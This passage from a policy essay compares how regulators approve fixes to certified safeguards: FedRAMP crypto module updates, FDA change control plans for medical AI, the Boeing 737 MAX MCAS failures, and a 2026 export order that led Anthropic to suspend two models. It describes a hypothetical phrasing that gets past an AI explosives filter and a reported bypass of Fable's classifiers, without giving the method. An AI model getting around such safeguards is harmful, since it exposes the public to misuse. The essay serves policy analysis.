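FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still lets providers use updated versions of validated modules, but an October 2026 note excludes any new algorithms in those updates. These newer rules become compulsory for existing providers during 2027. The exclusion affects post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. OpenSSL added two of them in April 2025 and received a certificate about 19 months later. In December 2026, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either one. The exception for updates therefore works well for a corrected safeguard, but a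 provider whose service must use validated modules still has to wait to use a new kind of protection.

The newer rules also cover only updates to modules with "active validations", which appears to leave out patches to modules on the historical list. They drop the six-month deadline, so manufacturers are under less pressure to finish the validation they postponed.

### Replacing a faulty AI safeguard

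An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose a regulator has approved a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make explosives, and users find a phrasing that gets past it. If the approval covers only that exact version, the developer has to choose between an approved filter with a known flaw and a repaired one without approval. Under a rule like FedRAMP's, the developer would install the repaired filter at once, tell the regulator which version was running, and submit it for review by a deadline.

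The main difference is that encryption is easier to test. An encryption algorithm has a correct output for every input, so a computer can quickly detect many mistakes. A filter has no complete list of correct answers. A retrained filter might block the new phrasing but let through an old one, or start refusing ordinary chemistry questions. The developer could rerun every test that the approved filter had passed, which would catch some of these faults but not those nobody had thought to test for.

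The rule would also have to define what counts as a fix, or developers could describe any new model as one. NIST's faster route relies on a laboratory to confirm that the manufacturer changed nothing else. An assessor could probably do the same for a filter that is separate from the model. Checking a safeguard trained into the model would be much harder, because retraining can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Medical regulators have tried to manage this problem by agreeing on some updates in advance.

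## Pre-approved updates for medical AI

Developers can often improve the accuracy of an AI tool that reads medical scans by retraining it on more scans. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most such tools before anyone sells them, and it normally reviews one fixed version. A retrained tool may therefore need a new review, during which hospitals keep using the less accurate version. Since 2023, the FDA has authorised some AI devices together with plans for future updates, which developers can then release without seeking authorisation again.

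### How the FDA reviews AI devices

Software counts as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The route to market depends on the device's risk and novelty, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. Most AI tools go through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate takes the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the developer has to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

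By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after it reaches the market. Developers generally lock the model at authorisation, so it doesn't learn from data from later patients.

The developer of a device with 510(k) clearance must make a new FDA submission if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and otherwise keeps a record of the change. A small software fix therefore rarely causes the problem that encryption patches did. But retraining a model to catch more disease is meant to improve its effectiveness, so the most useful updates are the most likely to need review.

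The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the developer to answer questions. Two decisions from April 3, 2026, listed in Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, illustrate how much review times vary. Based on the submission years in their file numbers, a United Imaging scanner was cleared within about three months, while a De Novo tool that distinguishes Parkinson-like diseases on brain scans took at least 15 months.

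### The plan and its legal basis

The FDA proposed a way to avoid repeated submissions in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A developer needs no new submission under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has authorised.

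The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a developer can't bring a weak product to market by promising to improve it. If a rival uses the device as its predicate, the law requires the rival to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not an updated one. This stops changes no official has examined from becoming the standard for later devices. But the rival may only need to match the older, less accurate version, at least until the FDA clears the updated one in a later submission.

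The FDA explained what it wants in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported that the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The 2025 version kept the same three parts of a plan.

The first part describes each planned change and the performance the developer expects from it. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what results the update must achieve. The third, the impact assessment, compares the changed device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

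Although the guidance isn't binding, developers must follow an authorised plan. If a developer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

### What developers can change

A plan can cover retraining on the same type of data to improve accuracy, adding new sources of that data (such as another brand of scanner), and improving performance for a group of patients already within the device's approved use. The FDA wants plans to contain a few specific changes that the developer can test. It will also consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, though both need more explanation.

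The device has to keep its intended use. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of a tool that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The developer retrains it under a plan and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. That could help patients greatly, but the plan included no method for testing predictions, so the developer needs a new submission before it can offer the feature. A skin-lesion tool for doctors would also need a new submission before patients could use it themselves.

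Even a planned change needs a new submission if the developer can't follow the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a developer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard to determine the correct answers, so the whole update falls outside the plan.

### A stroke tool, step by step

Suppose a tool checks brain scans for signs of stroke and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. The authorised version flags 88 percent of strokes and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the other scans. The developer expects to collect many more scans, so its plan allows it to retrain the model to miss fewer strokes.

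The plan requires a test on 2,000 scans, 600 of which show a stroke. All the scans come from five hospitals that supplied no training data, and the engineers who retrain the model can't see them. Three specialists decide which scans show a stroke. The old and updated versions of the model then analyze every scan. The update must flag significantly more strokes than the old version, and its false-alarm rate must not be more than two percentage points higher, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

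| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes flagged, out of 600 | 528 (88%) | 564 (94%) | 576 (96%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,400 | 140 (10%) | 154 (11%) | 196 (14%) |
| Result | | Release | Do not release |

Update A wrongly flags 26 scans that the old version passed, and correctly passes 12 that the old version flagged. The net increase is 14 false alarms, or one percentage point, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. This is just within the limit, so the developer updates the label, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

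Update B finds even more strokes but fails on false alarms. The developer has to record the failure and keep the old version in use. It may repeat the test if something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file, caused the failure. It shouldn't keep adjusting the model and retesting it on the same 2,000 scans until it passes, because the model would then fit those scans better than it fits new patients. The FDA asks developers how they will prevent this.

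Refusing Update B means missing more strokes. In a hospital that scans 1,000 patients a month, 50 of whom have had a stroke, the old version misses six strokes and raises 95 false alarms, while Update B would miss two and raise 133. Some doctors would accept 38 more false alarms to find four more strokes, while others would worry that staff would start ignoring the alerts. The plan prevents the developer from making that choice alone after seeing the results, but the developer can still send Update B to the FDA as a new submission, where reviewers can weigh it.

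Update A misses three strokes a month instead of six, and the plan lets hospitals use it without waiting for a new review. If 100 hospitals of this size used the tool and a review took five months, the old version would miss 1,500 strokes in that time that the update would have flagged. Radiologists would still read those scans, but later, and stroke patients can lose brain function during the delay.

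The plan should also set limits for individual groups of patients, because average performance can improve while performance for one group declines. But the test may include only 40 strokes in people under 50. If the share flagged fell from 88 to 80 percent, the tool would miss about three more, which could easily be due to chance.

For this reason, the developer keeps monitoring the tool after release. In this plan, it restores the old version within two days if the tool misses more than 12 percent of confirmed strokes in a month or raises false alarms on more than 13 percent of other scans. The 12 percent limit is the old version's miss rate. The FDA's guidance lists such a rollback as something to consider, not as a requirement. The rollback works only if hospitals tell the developer which patients had strokes.

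At least one developer has made a similar update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a serious lung disease. The new version had to meet the same limits for missed cases and false alarms as the original, on a test set with no patients from the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in each subgroup.

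### Few devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent).

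These counts are hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that in 2025 the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Inconsistent records are probably part of the reason, since the FDA's database didn't match the device's summary for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. By any of these counts, most developers still have to go back to the FDA for a significant update.

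Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers are unidentified. One barrier may be timing, because a developer has to define and justify future updates while it is still trying to get its first version to market, and questions about the plan could delay the device. If the developer withdraws a deficient plan, the FDA may authorise the device alone, which gives a company in a hurry an easy way to avoid the delay.

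### Recalls and declining accuracy

A study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

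These numbers can be used to argue both against relaxing the rules and for letting corrections through quickly. A fault that appears within months suggests that the first review, or the testing behind it, was too weak, but it also means that hospitals are often using a device that needs correcting. The study provides little evidence about updates made under plans, because hardly any of the 950 devices had one. Recalls also include corrections such as software fixes, so they don't always remove a device from hospitals.

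Recalls also miss the slow decline in accuracy that can follow when a hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this decline because no one has to report it. A locked model may therefore get worse for years without appearing in the figures, so leaving it unchanged isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

### Changes that nobody planned

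A plan helps only with updates the developer could foresee. If doctors discover that the stroke tool fails on patients with metal implants, and the repair needs a new kind of input, the developer has to make a new submission, however urgent the repair is. Unexpected faults are often the ones that most need correcting, so the plan may do little to speed up the most important repairs.

Defenders can reply that many of the updates developers want are predictable. Most of the changes in the radiology plans concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, review could delay improvements in surgical AI. Developers can also ask the FDA to amend their plans. This takes another submission, but reviewers concentrate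 on what has changed. The approach has also spread beyond the US. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, and an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The reply is weaker for generative AI. A tool that writes reports in free text has no single miss rate to set a limit on, and its developer may build it on another company's general-purpose model and have no control over when that model changes. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor such devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the proposal to sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do. It also warned that a framework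 badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Developers who test their own updates

Critics also worry that plans weaken scrutiny. The FDA approves the test in advance, but the developer runs it, judges the result and releases the update. In the delay test, this reduces T to the time the developer needs for its own checks, but c, the share of harmful updates caught, then depends on how honestly and carefully the developer carries out those checks.

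Outsiders can see little of this. *Evaluating Transparency* scored the public documents for the radiology plans on an eight-point scale, and they averaged five. None of the public summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or set a level of decline that would trigger retraining. Developers may have given these details to the FDA and withheld them from the public as trade secrets, but hospitals can't check. The evidence behind the original versions isn't always strong either. Developers have not tested most cleared AI devices for their effect on patients' health, according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

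Supporters answer that a plan replaces one kind of review with another. Officials examine the data, the method and the pass mark before the developer knows how the update will perform, which makes it harder for the developer to choose a test afterwards that favors the update. The developer must also keep the records it would otherwise have sent to the FDA.

The FDA has refused to go much further. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked it to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools like the one in the example, from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the exemption would have applied to developers that already had clearance for a similar device, provided they monitored the new one after release. RSNA, the main society of radiologists in North America, agreed that the petition described real problems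 but called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful".

The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026, and suggested using change control plans instead. Its main evidence, described in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was a review of every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection software. The agency had put all of these submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results, although many of the developers already had a clearance. This suggests that experienced developers often submit inadequate tests, though it doesn't prove that the devices would have harmed anyone.

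According to the petition, radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that a radiologist often can't know whether the software is right about a particular patient. In breast screening, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out. The same difficulty applies to updates under a plan, so the tests before release have to catch most of the faults. *Evaluating Transparency* recommends that the FDA make standard public reporting a condition of every plan. Publishing the test results for each update as well would add little work, since developers already have to record them.

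## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety function that passed with too little review

In most of the cases so far, review delayed something that would probably have reduced harm. US regulators made the opposite error with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they certified in 2017 without properly examining a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS so that the plane would handle the way safety rules require. MCAS played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

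### Certifying a changed aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. A completely new design must meet the latest safety rules. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate instead. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA then examines the changed parts and any parts the changes affect. Other parts can stay under older rules. The FAA can also excuse the manufacturer from a newer rule if following it would be impractical or would add little to safety.

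The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth version derived from it. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reviewed the certification. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), some elements of the design were still based on the 1967 original. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and expensive to install a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Such systems have been common on new types of airliner since 1982.

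Like the Clean Air Act's exemption for old coal plants, the Changed Product Rule rewards a company for keeping an old design. Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep the 737 design. It was competing with Airbus's A320neo and had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX with little retraining.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this checking. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for five families of aircraft. At first, the FAA let the Boeing unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

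Most aviation regulators delegate in this way, and the panel did not think the practice unsafe as long as the regulator stays involved. But these employees represent the FAA while Boeing pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also instructed them in its procedures to try to settle problems internally before going to the FAA.

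### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them in a different position. Their size and position tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS countered the tendency by automatically turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

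Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Test flights then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a stronger version that worked at low speeds too. This version could move the stabiliser up to about 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with about 0.6 before.

The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it. In 2015, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

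### Assumptions about pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". In that time, the later version of MCAS could have moved the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's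 Democratic staff, found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. The expert panel could not find any study that supported the four-second figure.

Boeing's safety assessment also contained a questionable calculation. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that its probability was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the system's probability of failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the plane would be in a particular range of flight conditions at the time. This let the system fail 1,000 times as often and still meet the limit. The panel said that the factor was meant for choosing test flights. Using the factor also makes sense only if the failure is hazardous just in those rare conditions, but both planes that crashed had just taken off.

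### What the FAA and the pilots didn't know

After Boeing strengthened MCAS, it did not repeat its analyses of possible failures or update the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit documents on the increase in MCAS's power. Some FAA staff, in separate groups, had heard fragments of information about MCAS. Many of the MAX documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them.

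A few hours after the managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee's staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the earlier 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised it as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives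 at Boeing agreed with the plan.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, MCAS began pushing down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX on its way to Jakarta because a newly installed sensor was giving a false reading. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

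A different crew flew the same plane the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual, but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

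MCAS was not the only cause. A better log entry, for example, might have helped the second Lion Air crew. But the loss of one sensor is an ordinary fault, and the panel wanted manufacturers to eliminate such hazards through design where they can and rely less on pilots reacting quickly.

Boeing also knew that a warning that could have helped pilots was faulty. The message should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, with the launch of a larger model. Boeing chose to wait, whereas cloud providers had often delayed encryption patches because of the certification rules.

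### A review that followed the rules

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the process still left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

One reason is how the Changed Product Rule defines the scope of a review. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the sensors fell outside the review. But the sensors affected MCAS, and in both crashes a bad reading triggered MCAS. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine unchanged parts that can affect a change.

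The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate analysis of its unusual use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The panel also thought FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but the necessary facts were available at the time. Boeing staff had already raised concerns about the single sensor, the repeated activations and the slow reaction in the simulator.

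### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA's summary of the return to service (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two problems to fix. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and, according to Insurance Journal (2020), no longer operates repeatedly. This time the FAA checked the design changes itself, according to HSToday. It finished on November 18, 2020, about 20 months after grounding the plane.

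Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation called it a necessary "course correction". The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, explain how it can fail, and report later changes to it. Pilots' manuals must describe such systems. The FAA now approves each employee who represents it at a manufacturer, and the Act protects these employees from interference and gives them the right to contact the agency directly. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on a critical design feature.

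The FAA has been slower to update the Changed Product Rule itself. The inspector general's office recommended an update in February 2021 and still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026.

The Act also caused a delay. It required modern crew alerting on any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022, and Boeing's last two MAX models missed that date. Congress exempted them on condition that all MAX planes receive another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. But it let airlines wait to upgrade their existing planes until three years after the largest model, the MAX 10, was certified. The FAA certified the MAX 10 only in October 2026, after years of delays (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Each delay to the MAX 10 therefore postponed the upgrade deadline for planes already carrying passengers.

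Boeing has regained a different delegated power, the final check that each finished plane is fit to fly. The FAA had taken over this check for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns doing it. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA announced in July 2026 that both were reaching similar findings and that Boeing could certify all the planes itself. Taking turns is a sensible way to test a delegate, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their work with its own. We learn little from it about how well Boeing's staff review new designs. A final check of each plane would not have caught the danger of MCAS, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

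### When a safeguard adds a hazard

MCAS was a safety function in the narrow sense that it helped a more fuel-efficient plane meet existing handling rules, but it also created a new way for the plane to crash. A developer who calls something a safeguard may therefore be describing only its purpose. A regulator also needs to know what the safeguard does when it receives bad data, and whether it can do more than it could at the last review.

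Under the delay test, a longer review of the MAX would have seemed to do little harm. Airlines would have kept flying earlier 737s, at a time when only about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide ended in a fatal crash. Boeing would have lost sales and airlines would have spent more on fuel, but the delay would probably have caused few deaths. Delaying the stroke tool in the previous section would have done people much more harm.

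More paperwork from Boeing would probably not have helped. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) dates Boeing's first application to January 2012, so certification took just over five years. The panel found that the process had produced "a large number of large documents" and focused on so many small details that it was hard to see the whole. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design of MCAS. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether the delegation process could be less bureaucratic, because its layers stifled communication. Another report in the same style would probably have gone unread like the others. A single current description of MCAS, sent to an FAA engineer whenever the system's powers changed, would have been shorter and far more useful.

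Stricter review can also encourage concealment. Boeing employees described MCAS as part of an older function because a new one would attract more scrutiny. An AI developer could do the same if the law required review of new safeguards but not of changes to old ones. Suppose a hospital's AI system controls drug pumps, and a safeguard can lower a dose slightly when a monitor reports an overdose. The developer then lets the safeguard stop the drug altogether, still based on one monitor. The developer might call this a minor update, but a faulty monitor could now cut off a drug that keeps a patient alive. Tests for who may use a fast path would have to catch that change while letting an ordinary bug fix through. The law could require a one-page statement of what the safeguard can do by itself, which inputs it relies on and what has changed since the last review.

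## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic responded by shutting both off worldwide. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted security teams that look for software flaws to fix. The shutdown therefore removed a defensive system as well as what officials feared was a hacking tool. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it already had a certification process for returning the plane to service, but US officials had no comparable process for AI.

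### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access so they can secure their systems. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the programme grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) gives a total of about 200, including the US government.

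Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

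### The order and its reversal

Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

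The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This explanation is more convincing for Fable, which by Anthropic's account reached hundreds of millions of people, than for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic had already vetted. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, many security teams include foreign nationals, and each partner would have had to keep them from using Mythos 5.

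Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited the department's evaluation of the risks "now presented". Access returned on July 1.

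### What defenders lost

The best-documented loss of access was at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency. Two people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing and no longer could. Constantin reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost access.

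Other Glasswing members kept the older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said on June 12 that the order would not affect its other models, and Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had the Preview, which had already found thousands of flaws. Partners that kept it lost only the advantage of Mythos 5 over the Preview, and they had been able to use Mythos 5 for just three days. Fable's users probably lost little defensive help, since Fable's classifiers blocked much security work.

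More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, nevertheless asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that such a restriction could slow patching. She said defenders had only a short time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to fully use the same technology.

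These were predictions made within four days of the order. Nobody appears to have measured any harm from the shutdown or identified a flaw that was fixed late because of it. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, because organisations rarely publish the dates on which they could have found a flaw.

A rough calculation suggests that a halt this short did limited damage to defence. Suppose that Mythos 5 would have helped each of 50 partners find two serious flaws a month that the Preview would have missed. A two-week halt would delay the discovery of about 46 flaws, by a week on average. If attackers find and use 1 percent of such flaws each month, the halt has about a one in ten chance of leading to an extra break-in. A six-month halt would lead to about 18. The harm grows much faster than the length of the halt because a longer halt delays more discoveries and delays each one for longer.

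### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had good reason to worry about what Mythos could do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been testing the security of internal networks.

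Anthropic denied that the bypass gave Fable's users those abilities. If it had, attackers could have begun using them at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, the company said that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws. Its later tests found that several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, attackers could get the same help from other models throughout the shutdown.

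Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are made at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

Much of the public record comes from one side:

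| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could do the same as the bypassed Fable | Anthropic alone, from its own tests |
| The new safeguard stops the bypass more than 99 percent of the time | Anthropic alone |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong | Anthropic alone, describing CAISI's view |
| The government evaluated the risk itself before acting | Kessler, without published results |
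| The government tested Fable and approved its release | A person close to Anthropic, speaking to Reuters |
| Officials tried to stop the release and failed | Axios, as reported by 9to5Mac |

The last two claims seem to conflict, but different officials may have taken different views.

The government could have been right to order a halt but wrong to continue it. Suppose that on June 12 there was a 5 percent chance that the bypass gave attackers serious new abilities, which would cause 100 units of harm a day. Halting Fable would then prevent an average of 5 units of harm a day. If the halt itself caused users and defenders 2 units of harm a day, it was worthwhile. Once tests had lowered the estimated chance to 1 percent, the halt would prevent only 1 unit a day and should have ended. Comparing Fable's output with that of weaker models probably takes days rather than weeks, so the decision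 to start the halt is easier to defend than its length. Officials had reason to repeat Anthropic's tests themselves, though, since the company stood to gain from a reassuring answer.

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to block the bypass. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some programmers trying to fix bugs now get weaker help. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the new classifier prevented little misuse and made Fable slightly less useful for repairing software. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests.

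### Whether access is an export

Customers use Fable and Mythos over the internet, while the models stay on the provider's computers. Whether export law covers this kind of use is unsettled. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises technology companies, gives the most detailed account of the legal problem.

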